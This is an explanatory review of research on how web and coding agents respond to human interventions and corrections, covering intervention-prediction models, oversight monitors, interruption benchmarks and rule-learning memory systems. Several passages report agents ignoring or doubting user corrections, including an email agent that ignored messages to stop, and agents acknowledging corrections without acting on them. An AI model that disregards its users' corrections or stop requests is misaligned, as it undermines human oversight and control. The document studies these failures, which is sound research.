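The study can't establish that the predictions caused the gains. Guo and colleagues attribute the gains solely to modelling interventions because the underlying agent was the same, but they didn't randomly assign participants to the two systems. The four who returned may have been those who enjoyed the first round most, and the 12 newcomers had no earlier system to compare with. The researchers combined the two groups after finding no significant difference between them, though for two of the six statements they report only that p was above 0.01, not the usual threshold of 0.05. With only four people in one group, even a large difference could go undetected.

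PlowPilot also changed two things at once, choosing when to prompt and removing most of the need to watch. In the test, the tuned LLaVA prompted at about one step in 15. If the versions in PlowPilot behaved similarly, only about half of typical runs, which take seven to nine steps, would have included a prompt. People might have been just as pleased with equally rare prompts at random moments. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, random checks at the best rate did nearly as well as carefully scheduled ones.

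A fairer experiment would have each person try two conditions in random order, one with prompts at the predicted steps and one with the same number of prompts at random steps. It should also check the finished tasks, because the published PlowPilot results are only ratings. The tuned models missed 29 of the 37 interventions in the test, and those 29 happened because someone was watching. If PlowPilot leads people to believe they can look away, they may miss the same mistakes, and they could rate the system higher even as its results get worse.

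### Whether people should step in

The system predicts whether a person like those in the recordings would step in. Guo and colleagues write on their project page that it "predicts high-value decision points", but people don't always step in when it matters. If a buyer overlooks a $140 price, the model learns from the recording to continue past it. A model that copied people perfectly would also copy their oversights, including those caused by CowPilot's five-second limit.

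It would also copy interventions that software could have handled, such as breaking the agent out of a loop. The best response to a loop is probably to tell the agent to try something else without involving the person, but the CowCorpus models can only choose between asking the person and continuing.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained a monitor for coding agents that chooses among three options before each action. It can allow the action, redirect the agent with a suggestion, or pause for information or permission that only a person can give. It is meant to allow an imperfect action unless there is good reason to think that stepping in would help finish the task.

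It is hard to judge in advance when a person will step in, so the training used hindsight. GPT-5.5 labelled moments from recorded runs using guidelines written by people, and human reviewers rejected 25.3% of the interventions it proposed. A large "teacher" model then learned to judge actions with access to what happened next. A small "student" model learned to match the teacher's judgments using only the earlier part of the run, because a monitor has only that information in real use.

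The monitor raised task completion by up to 14% on a set of 50 programming tasks and up to 10% on a set of 100 tasks with important details missing. The better of its two versions had an F1 score of 0.79 for interventions, compared with 0.302 for the tuned Gemma. These scores come from different data, so they aren't directly comparable. Part of the gap is probably because most of the monitor's labels came from one model following one set of guidelines, while the CowCorpus labels reflect the habits of many people.

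Even these labels don't measure whether stepping in would have helped. Each recording contains only what happened after one choice, stepping in or not. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the label is therefore an informed judgment about what would have happened after the other. Measuring the effect requires running the same tasks with and without the intervention.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to predict whether an agent was going to fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the model rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning.

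On questions that required facts from several articles, two agents did about the same or slightly worse with these interventions, while the success rate of a third, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64.0% to 38.5% or lower. All three agents also did worse on GAIA's research and reasoning questions. They improved slightly on simulated household chores, where they failed most of the time with or without the interventions.

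A short formula accounts for this. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that stepping in rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by:

pr − (1 − p)d

In a pilot with the household chores, p was about 0.89, r about 0.12 and d about 0.56, so the gain was about 4.5 percentage points (0.107 − 0.062). With the same r and d, stepping in would do more harm than good for any agent that failed fewer than 82% of its tasks. The strongest web agents fail only a few in every hundred short tasks, so even a small chance of spoiling a successful run could outweigh the benefit of fixing failed ones.

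A person's correction should work better than these warnings, because it can supply the missing size or date, while the warnings only predicted failure. The agents were also fairly weak. But the experiment shows that knowing a run is likely to fail isn't enough to justify interrupting it. ReCoF predicts whether an agent will repair its own error, and anyone using it to trigger interventions would also need to check that interrupting helps.

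### Why people stepped in

The CowCorpus models also don't predict the reason for an intervention. They output the same "ask the user" whether the agent is stuck in a loop, has ignored the price limit or is about to choose a colour the buyer hates. PlowPilot can therefore stop at the right moment without having a useful question to ask.

Robotics researchers have tried to learn more from when people intervene. USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, describes a method for training a robot from a handful of interventions by an expert. If a robot moves quickly toward a glass of water, most people will stop it before it touches the glass, because they expect a spill. The timing is evidence of what they expect to happen and what they want to avoid. The method also learns from periods when the expert does nothing, on the assumption that the robot's actions were good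 enough.

Both ideas are harder to apply to web agents. An expert guiding a robot is watching it, so doing nothing probably means they approve, but a web user may not be watching, so it isn't safe to assume the same of them. There are also few reasons to stop a robot that is about to hit a glass, but when a buyer blocks a click on the orange pair, the timing reveals very little about what they objected to.

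## What an agent does with a correction during the task

Suppose the shoe buyer looks at the browser after the agent has filled the cart and types "I meant women's shoes". The message is easy to understand but harder to act on. The agent has to find the earlier choices that depended on the old reading: the search, the pair and the size, since men's and women's sizes differ. It has to undo those choices on the page, including taking the men's pair out of the cart. It should also keep what is still valid, such as the shop and the $100 limit, and check that the price filter is still on, because a new search may clear it.

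*Revisable by Design* (2026) treats this as three decisions: how far back to go, which effects to undo, and how to continue. The cost of adapting has two parts:

cost = undoing + abandoned work

If the agent is eight steps into the run and goes back to its first search, it discards those eight steps and needs one more to empty the cart, for a total of nine. If the buyer had written "not orange" instead, the agent could return to the list it reached after step 4, discarding four steps and using one to empty the cart, for a total of five. Going back further than necessary wastes work, but the agent leaves part of the old task in place if it doesn't go back far enough.

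Agents rarely have a general "undo", so a web agent usually has to reverse an action the way a person would, for example by finding the "remove" button. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to reverse earlier actions in only 27 of 435 works.

### A correction that never reaches the page

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent opens a map site's directions page, enters a starting point downtown and presses "Go". The user then adds that the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum in the city.

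Both travel times depend on the starting point, so the agent needs to change the "From" field and calculate both routes again. The destination and the method can stay the same. In the successful run, the agent does this and reports the new difference. In the failed run, it acknowledges the message but leaves the old starting point in the field, then reports a comparison based on the downtown route.

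The agent understood the words but still gave the wrong answer. The map would have shown no error, because a route from downtown is also valid. The user would have trouble noticing the mistake too, unless they knew roughly how long the walk should take or looked at the "From" field.

### Success after one message

The map task comes from InterruptBench, which Zou and colleagues built from the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a smaller, human-checked version of WebArena. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an altered request and a later message that restored the original meaning. The message added a missing requirement, revised a wrong one or retracted an unnecessary one.

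The researchers first ran each agent on the altered request alone. They then replayed that run, inserted the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue from the same page. They marked the result against the final request. The published counts give these success rates, first without the message and then with it:

| Model | Added requirement | Revised requirement | Retracted requirement |
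|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Every model used the messages to some extent. The high starting figures for retractions are odd, because the researchers wanted every message to change the right answer. Either some messages didn't change it, or the agents ignored the extra condition anyway.

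Most successes came quickly. When the message added a requirement, Opus had completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions of it and 55% within thirty. Between those two points, Sonnet went from 40% to 44% and Haiku from 33% to 38%. Of the tasks Opus hadn't completed after ten actions, it completed only about one in ten during the next twenty. A person who sees no result ten actions after sending a correction should probably look at the page again.

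Retractions shortened every model's runs, by an average of between 1.7 actions for Mistral and 8.1 for Opus. Added requirements hardly changed the number of actions, with averages ranging from one fewer for Opus to 0.8 more for Sonnet. The amount of text the models generated after an added requirement varied more, from 38 extra tokens (short chunks of text) per run for Qwen3 to 1,699 for Haiku. About 93% of Haiku's extra text came from runs that failed both with and without the message. In the 52 runs that the message rescued, Haiku took 2.3 fewer actions and generated 331 more tokens. (The paper's text gives much higher costs for these rescued runs, but its table assigns those figures to three runs that succeeded only without the message.)

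### Three messages and different timing

In another test, the researchers split the missing information across three messages of mixed types. Opus succeeded on 5.45% of tasks before any message, 21.21% after one, 36.36% after two and 41.82% after three. Most of this rise is to be expected, since the messages gave the agent information it needed.

All these tests end with the same 165 original tasks, but Opus completed 91 of them after one added requirement and only 69 after three mixed messages. Several corrections seem harder to incorporate than one, although the starting requests also differed.

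DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell from 21.21% after two messages to 20.61% after three, a difference of one task (35 to 34). Zou and colleagues suggest that later messages can interfere with earlier ones. That may happen, but a one-task drop is weak evidence for it. The lack of improvement is better evidence of a problem, since the third message was supposed to supply something essential.

The results on timing are less reliable. Opus scored 47% when the message came 20% of the way through the task, and between 55% and 57% at the three later points. Smaller models reportedly do worse when a message comes late, but the published rows for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical at 40%, 60% and 80%, down to the results for each website. Their shared score at the 60% point, 27.88%, is close to DeepSeek's result in the main test and ten points below Haiku's, so someone probably copied DeepSeek's rows into Haiku's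 place.

### Separating the correction from the task

A success rate of 55% could mean that Opus handles corrections badly or that the tasks are hard. The runs without a message don't show which, because the agents in them never received the full request.

On the larger WebArena benchmark, where agents get the full request at the start, the same Claude models scored 65.3% (Opus), 58.5% (Sonnet) and 53.1% (Haiku), according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. These scores are 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the models' results for added requirements in InterruptBench. The comparison suggests that task difficulty explains most of Opus's failures, and that the interruption may explain some of the rest.

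The size of the gap is very uncertain, though, because Anthropic used a different harness, a modified grader and a wider set of tasks. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) points out that exact text matching, answer format and when an agent stops can all change a score without changing what the agent achieved. These figures also don't cover Qwen3, DeepSeek or Mistral.

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a fairer comparison, giving each agent the same requirements either all at the start or with some added during the run. Across 30 tasks and five models, the score for requirements met rose in 48 of the 150 comparisons, fell in 42 and stayed the same in 60. The average score barely changed.

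Models varied widely around that average. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse in 14 tasks and better in five when requirements came later. On the two benchmarks that supplied the tasks, its average score fell from 0.94 to 0.83 and from 0.74 to 0.57. Qwen3.8 Flash did better in 11 tasks and worse in three. One possible reason is that requirements given in stages break a long task into manageable parts, which helps some models more than it disrupts them.

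So an interruption doesn't always reduce an agent's success. But this comparison included only additions, which usually require the agent to undo less work than a changed date or a withdrawn condition. Thirty tasks per model is also a small sample, particularly on live websites that can change between runs.

### Newer agents and the right first reaction

The full DynaRev benchmark has 181 tasks on live websites, including tasks where the user replaces an earlier requirement. Some revisions depend on what the agent finds. For example, a user who asked for a daytime flight may accept an overnight one if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

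Each message arrives when the agent reaches a particular stage, such as seeing the first search results. This is better than sending it at a fixed percentage of the run, because at InterruptBench's 60% mark, one agent may still be searching while another is about to report. In a sample of tasks, the first message came on average 57% of the way through the original run, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points.

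| Model | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met | Appropriate first reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | 68.8% |

For the last column, a language model judged whether the agent's next actions (three at most) fitted the new message. All five models reacted appropriately about two-thirds of the time, but an appropriate reaction only weakly predicted how the run would end. Opus 5.5 met 67.7% of the requirements in the message after an appropriate reaction and 62.8% after an inappropriate one.

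A change of direction after a correction therefore doesn't mean that the problem is solved. In one run, the agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable, then chose the more expensive one anyway. The link between changing direction and solving the problem may be stronger than it looks, because three actions are few and the judge can make mistakes. The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was also one of the models it judged, and it had the highest rate of full success.

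### Rewriting the request and keeping the page

Zhang and colleagues also tested how a harness should handle a revision, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a subset of the tasks. The harness could merge all the user's messages into one updated request, clear the agent's history, or reset the browser.

| What the harness did | Share of requirements met | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on as before | 64.7% | 50.3 |
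| Rewrote the request | 71.8% | 44.9 |
| Cleared the history | 64.8% | 53.6 |
| Cleared the history and rewrote the request | 66.3% | 52.8 |
| Reset the browser and cleared the history | 58.6% | 59.7 |
| Did all three | 52.5% | 61.5 |

Starting again would have fixed the map agent's outdated "From" field, but across these tasks it threw away useful work, and some agents ran out of steps. It was better to leave the browser open and give the agent one current request, such as "women's running shoes under $100, any colour but orange". The agent still has to check the open page against the new request. That request also has to be accurate, since leaving out a condition would cause the same problem that compaction can cause.

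Research on tasks outside the browser helps explain why an updated request might work. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on coding, maths and other tasks, given either directly or through a conversation with many replaced and withdrawn requirements. In the hardest version, Claude Opus 4.7's rate of fully correct answers fell from 59.2% to 18.4%. Conversation length was only a small part of the problem. In a separate test, the average score was 0.778 for a direct request, 0.734 for a conversation without changes, and 0.469 for an equally long conversation in which the requirements changed.

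In another test, keeping an explicit list of current requirements raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still far below the score for a direct request. An agent can also keep relying on conclusions it drew from a requirement that no longer applies. Suppose the shoe buyer needs delivery by Saturday, so the agent rules out three shops, and then the buyer says Monday is fine. The agent has to remember why it ruled those shops out and look at them again, even though no field on the page needs changing.

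*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) spread each task over up to seven messages, with far more changes than most shopping trips would involve. The losses varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on maths problems and from 86% to 80% on programming tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84% on the programming tasks. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero on the programming tasks. Several agents, including GPT-5.1, reached the limit on tool calls per message, which may explain part of those drops.

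Models can also reject a correction. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested models, most of them open, by inserting updates while they were still reasoning about maths and programming problems. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late. In one example, the update said that scores started at 1, but the original problem said 0, and the model's reasoning began to question the update. Doubt of this kind accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after updates. Adding a note that the update came from the user solved the problem on the easier maths tests, but only partly on harder ones. These figures don't apply directly to web agents, which usually receive messages between actions. Doubt is also only one possible reason why Yue's email agent ignored her messages to stop.

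### When the page and the history disagree

The map agent's messages contained the right information, but the page still had the wrong information. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of mismatch in agents that use software tools. The researchers paused 319 runs after an agent had saved a wrong entry in a plan, such as the wrong meal for one day. They then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over and measured how many of the next two or three unfinished entries the models got right.

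When a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% when the note had no useful information. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value, while leaving the wrong one in the plan, lowered the result from 50% to 44%, probably because the models treated the entry as finished and did not fix it. Another possible reason the note worked better is that it came from the user, and models may give more weight to a user's message than to a record of past actions.

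A harness could make things worse by changing "chose men's shoes" to "chose women's shoes" in the agent's history without changing the cart. It would be better to keep the mistake in the history and add a note explaining what is wrong.

A takeover can create the opposite mismatch, where the page is right but the agent's history is out of date. In a second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, which used everyday apps, the history sometimes showed that a change had failed when it had gone through. The models completed 38% of tasks with the false record and 49% with the true one. CowPilot reduces this risk by adding the person's clicks to the agent's history.

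InterruptBench and DynaRev both give corrections in words, and the InterruptBench messages are deliberately clear and complete. Neither benchmark tests what an agent does after someone silently takes over, swaps the orange shoes for a black pair and hands back control. This could be easier for the agent than a typed correction, because the person has already fixed the page. But the clicks don't show the reason for the swap, so if the task also includes buying socks, the agent has to decide whether orange ones are acceptable.

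## Whether a correction carries over to later tasks

Someone asks an agent for toothpaste, then swaps the tube it put in the cart for one from a different brand that costs less, holds the same amount and arrives two days sooner. That fixes this order, but to choose well from the same products next month, the agent needs to know why the person made the swap.

### What one swap reveals

The person could have objected to the brand, the price, the size or the delivery date. Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh these reasons. The agent starts with a probability for each reason r and multiplies it by the chance of seeing this particular swap if r were the true reason:

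P(r | swap) = P(swap | r) P(r) / Σ P(swap | r′) P(r′)

Suppose the shop sells ten other tubes, and the person picks at random among those that would fix the problem. Eight come from other brands, so if the brand was the problem, the chance of picking this tube is 1/8. Four are cheaper and two arrive sooner, which gives 1/4 and 1/2. The new tube is the same size as the old one, so it wouldn't have fixed a problem with the size. With invented starting probabilities, the results are:

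| Reason | Before | Chance of this swap | After one swap | After a second swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 40% | 1/8 | 29% | 25% |
| Price | 30% | 1/4 | 43% | 75% |
| Size | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Delivery | 10% | 1/2 | 29% | 0% |

A month later, the person makes the second swap on a similar page. They again choose a cheaper tube of the same size from another brand, but this one arrives no sooner. Price is now the most likely reason, but there is still a one in four chance it was the brand. The calculation also assumes a single reason that stays the same. It would be wrong if the person was about to travel in the first month and wanted to save money in the second.

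Researchers treated people's behaviour as evidence about a hidden goal before web agents existed. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. They proved that the best pair of strategies needs only the current situation and the robot's belief about the reward, expressed as probabilities like those in the table.

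They also showed that doing a task well isn't always the best way to teach it. In one example, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if the robot starts with every θ equally likely and assumes the person chose the most valuable items, it will estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

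A toothpaste buyer could teach an agent in the same way, by picking a tube that differs from the agent's choice only in price. Few people shop like that, so the agent usually has to learn from replacements that differ in several ways at once.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, worked with corrections made by hand. If a robot arm carries a mug too high above a table, a person may push it down. A conventional controller returns to its old path when the person lets go. Theirs treats the push as evidence and changes how much weight it gives to each feature of the path, such as its height:

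new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

Ten people in a study spent less time and effort correcting the robot that learned this way. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10 out of 7, compared with 1.70 for the conventional controller. But each task had only two features, speed and the one that was wrong, so there was little doubt about what a push meant. The same rule applied to the toothpaste would increase the weight on both low price and fast delivery, although only one may have mattered. Bajcsy and colleagues left open how a robot should determine which feature a person is correcting, and when it should apply the lesson to a new task.

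### How far a correction reaches

Even if the agent learns that the person swapped toothpastes because of price, it can tell almost nothing from the swap about the scope of the correction. The person may want cheaper toothpaste this month, cheaper toothpaste every month, cheaper groceries, or cheaper everything, including running shoes.

If the agent applies a correction too narrowly, the person has to repeat it, which is annoying but easy to notice. If the agent applies it too widely, it may, for example, start buying the cheapest version of everything. That mistake is harder to notice because the products the person would have preferred never reach the cart.

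Fixing one case may also do nothing for others. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examines agents whose code or instructions change after a failure. In controlled tests with small open models, one model's repair rate rose by 20 percentage points when it was shown the failure, while a second model's 7-point gain could have been chance. Repairing that failure didn't reliably improve results on new tasks, and the gains there came mostly where several failures shared a cause that one edit could remove. The tests covered task failures and involved no users, but the same probably holds for users' corrections. If a user corrects an order because of a tube's price, a rule about price could help with many orders, while a rule against that tube would fix only one.

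### How people give corrections

Most of the evidence on learning from corrections comes from coding agents and chatbots, often with simulated users. The largest set of real corrections is probably *SWE-chat*, whose September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 coding sessions. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in 45.7% they pushed back after it had finished. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%.

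Pushback here includes redirecting the agent, rejecting its work and reporting that something is broken. Language models labeled the pushback, so the exact rate is uncertain. The developers all chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the code repository of the company that makes the recording tool. Sessions that ended with the user abandoning the agent's work are often missing.

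Many corrections don't describe the result the person wants. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 135 (41%) of 331 corrective or clarifying messages from SWE-chat pointed out a problem without stating what the result should be. In a shopping task, an equivalent would be "This is the wrong toothpaste."

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users to find out why feedback is often so thin. People reacted to the latest answer and gave just enough feedback to move the task along. Several admitted to repeating their request out of laziness. When that failed, they started a new chat, switched to another chatbot or did the work themselves. Some of the less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback.

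The researchers identified four barriers:

- The chatbot loses track of the goal, so the person has to keep restating it or gives up.
- Checking whether the chatbot has used the feedback takes effort, so people skip it.
- People know that something is wrong but struggle to put it into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
- People give too little detail for the chatbot to know what to change.

In a second study, 20 people did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with a version that had extra tools. They could, for example, highlight a passage and comment on it, or have the chatbot ask questions that turned a vague complaint into an instruction. With the tools, the share of feedback specific enough to act on rose from 66% to 91%, the share that referred to the goal rose from 32% to 58%, and the average message more than doubled in length. But the feedback wasn't significantly clearer, and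 people rated their productivity and the finished text about the same with both versions. Nine of the 20 still felt the burden of giving the right feedback was on them.

People can evidently give better corrections when the interface helps, but doing so takes more effort. Someone replacing a tube of toothpaste has even less reason to write an explanation than someone drafting a fellowship application.

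### Turning a correction into a rule

Agents often break a rule even when they have it in front of them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, showed this with about two months of one programmer's work with coding agents. They found 142 cases in which an agent had gone against a correction, and used them to build 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files. The task descriptions didn't mention the preferences. Six models then did the tasks with different kinds of help:

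| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 31.6% |
| Up to five past corrections found by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Every rule, in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with stated scope and a checker | 70.1% |

With Mem0, agents failed 57.5% of the checks. Some of those failures could be because Mem0 didn't find the right memory. The third row is stronger evidence, because those agents had every rule in their instructions and still broke 45% of the ones that applied. Some agents repeated a rule in their plans and then didn't follow it, much as agents in InterruptBench sometimes acknowledged a new message without acting on it.

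TellOnce adds a layer to the harness that learns rules and checks them, without retraining the model:

1. It looks for a correction in the user's message and uses the recent conversation to interpret it.
2. It decides whether the correction should last and where it applies, such as in one project or everywhere. It doesn't store instructions meant for a single task.
3. It compares the new rule with existing ones and adds, revises or replaces rules as needed.
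4. It writes a check where it can. A short program may be enough for a simple rule, while others need a language model's judgment. If no check is reliable, the agent still sees the rule as guidance.
5. It tries the check on invented examples, and activates it only if a separate model call labels them the same way.
6. In later tasks, it selects the rules that seem to apply and can block an action or ask the agent to revise its answer. The user's current instructions take priority over stored rules.

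The main tests used simulated users, who corrected the agents during a learning phase and then stopped. The table shows the percentage of steps or questions in which the agent violated at least one preference. PGMem was the best of the competing systems.

| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 34.7% |
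| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 68.8% |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 12.6% |
| Travel planning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The improvement is large, and the agents completed their tasks about as well as before. In travel planning, which is closest to what web agents do, most of the gain came from having clear rules in the agent's instructions. Selecting and checking the rules removed only another three or four percentage points. Selecting and checking helped much more on ClawArena, where information changes during the task, though agents still broke preferences in at least a third of the steps.

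### Comparing the results before and after

Rules like these depend on understanding the correction, which is difficult when the person has only said that something is wrong. LiveAsset therefore looks at the result the person objected to, the correction, and the revised result together. In the toothpaste case, it would compare the two tubes. Like the Bayesian calculation, this would rule out size but leave brand, price and delivery.

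The comparison is weaker evidence if the agent made the revision, because a person who says "not this one" and accepts the agent's next suggestion may only have found it good enough.

For each lesson, LiveAsset stores an explanation of why the result mattered, a list of requirements, and any facts the user gave. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the user rejects an invented claim in a review about how much time a hair styler saves. LiveAsset then stores a requirement to leave a placeholder when the real time is unknown, along with the reason that personal claims should reflect actual experience. When a later draft includes a claim about saving ten minutes, a checker uses the reason to decide that the requirement applies and has the agent revise the claim.

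The researchers compared LiveAsset with other methods, including simply giving the agent the full record of the earlier conversation. These are the scores with GPT-6 Luna, where 1 is the maximum:

| Method | Shopping and travel advice, same request | Ordering and booking, same request | Office workflows, changed tasks | Procedures, changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.132 | 0.228 | 0.641 | 0.815 |
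| Full record | 0.881 | 0.789 | 0.933 | 0.857 |
| Mem0 | 0.848 | 0.689 | 0.898 | 0.832 |
| TellOnce | 0.882 | 0.728 | 0.749 | 0.806 |
| LiveAsset | 0.954 | 0.898 | 0.956 | 0.861 |

In the shopping and booking tests, the agent repeats a request that the simulated user has already corrected, so the strong results there show that it can remember what went wrong last time but don't test scope. The last two columns do test scope, and LiveAsset's lead over the full record is small in both. With the other model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the full record did better on office workflows, scoring 0.957 to LiveAsset's 0.866. Liu and colleagues emphasise LiveAsset's lead over the other memory systems on changed tasks, which makes its advantage look larger than it is. Still, a full record grows with every task, so an agent can't keep using one forever.

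When the researchers hid the explanations from the agent and the checker but kept the requirements, the share of requirements met fell by 3.4 to 13.7 percentage points across three sets of repeated tasks and both models. Knowing why the person made a correction seems to help an agent follow it. If a person took over without explaining why, a harness would have to infer the reason or ask.

### The closest tests of web agents

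No published study seems to follow real people's corrections of a web agent into later tasks. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) comes close by testing whether web agents can learn preferences from past browsing. The benchmark has 480 tasks on copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a map site. In one task, the user asks how long a journey will take, and the agent has to work out from earlier runs that this user cycles.

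| What the best agent had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 9.2% |
| Recordings of past browsing | 15.6% |
| The user's full list of preferences | 68.3% |
| Only the preference that mattered | 82.9% |

Two people who watched a sample of the recordings identified the right preference 85.8% of the time on average, but unlike the agents, they didn't have to search for the relevant recording first. All the agents also used GPT-5-nano, a small model, to infer the preference from the recordings, so a stronger setup could probably do better than 15.6%.

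The gap between the last two rows is a rough measure of the scope problem. The best agent did almost 15 percentage points worse with the full list of preferences than with only the relevant one. The full list helped far more than user profiles did in PersonaCUABench, because each AdaptArena task depends on a preference from the list.

An agent could also ask whether a correction applies to later tasks. In the earlier toothpaste example, a question took 20 seconds to answer and saved an expected 15, so it wasn't worth asking. But if the answer also applies to next month's tube, it saves another 15 seconds. The question is then worth asking if there is more than a one in three chance that the answer will still apply next month.

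Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, built a method that estimates how much an answer would improve each kind of future task, adds up these gains, and subtracts the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing personal information. In their simulation of 20 tasks per user, about a third of the preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the answers would be reused in later tasks. An agent that considered one task at a time learned 5.1% of these preferences, while theirs learned 80.3%. Asking about everything was worse than asking nothing. The study used artificial users and no live websites, so the exact figures are weak evidence about real shoppers.

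### When a stored preference does harm

A stored preference can go out of date without the user saying so, but TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it. Someone who bought cheap toothpaste during a difficult month probably won't tell the agent when their finances improve. Zhou and colleagues tested rule changes mostly in small controlled checks, so it isn't clear how well TellOnce would work for someone whose tastes keep changing.

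An agent can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models misjudged which past information was relevant and used personal details unnecessarily. In a shared household, an agent that remembers one person's swap could change what everyone gets.

Stored preferences are a privacy risk too, even when accurate. A few years of pharmacy orders could reveal an illness or a pregnancy. Wang and colleagues count this risk among the drawbacks of asking, but an agent that learns from swaps collects the same kind of information without asking.

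Checking makes agents follow their stored rules more reliably, including bad ones. If a rule about which toothpaste to buy is wrong, an agent that often ignores its rules will sometimes buy the right toothpaste anyway, but a checker could make the agent put it back.

The agent could reduce all these risks by showing the person the rule before saving it. After the swap, it could ask whether to choose cheaper toothpaste from now on or just this once. The person would still remember the reason, and answering would take one click. An editable list of saved rules would let people update them if their preferences change later.
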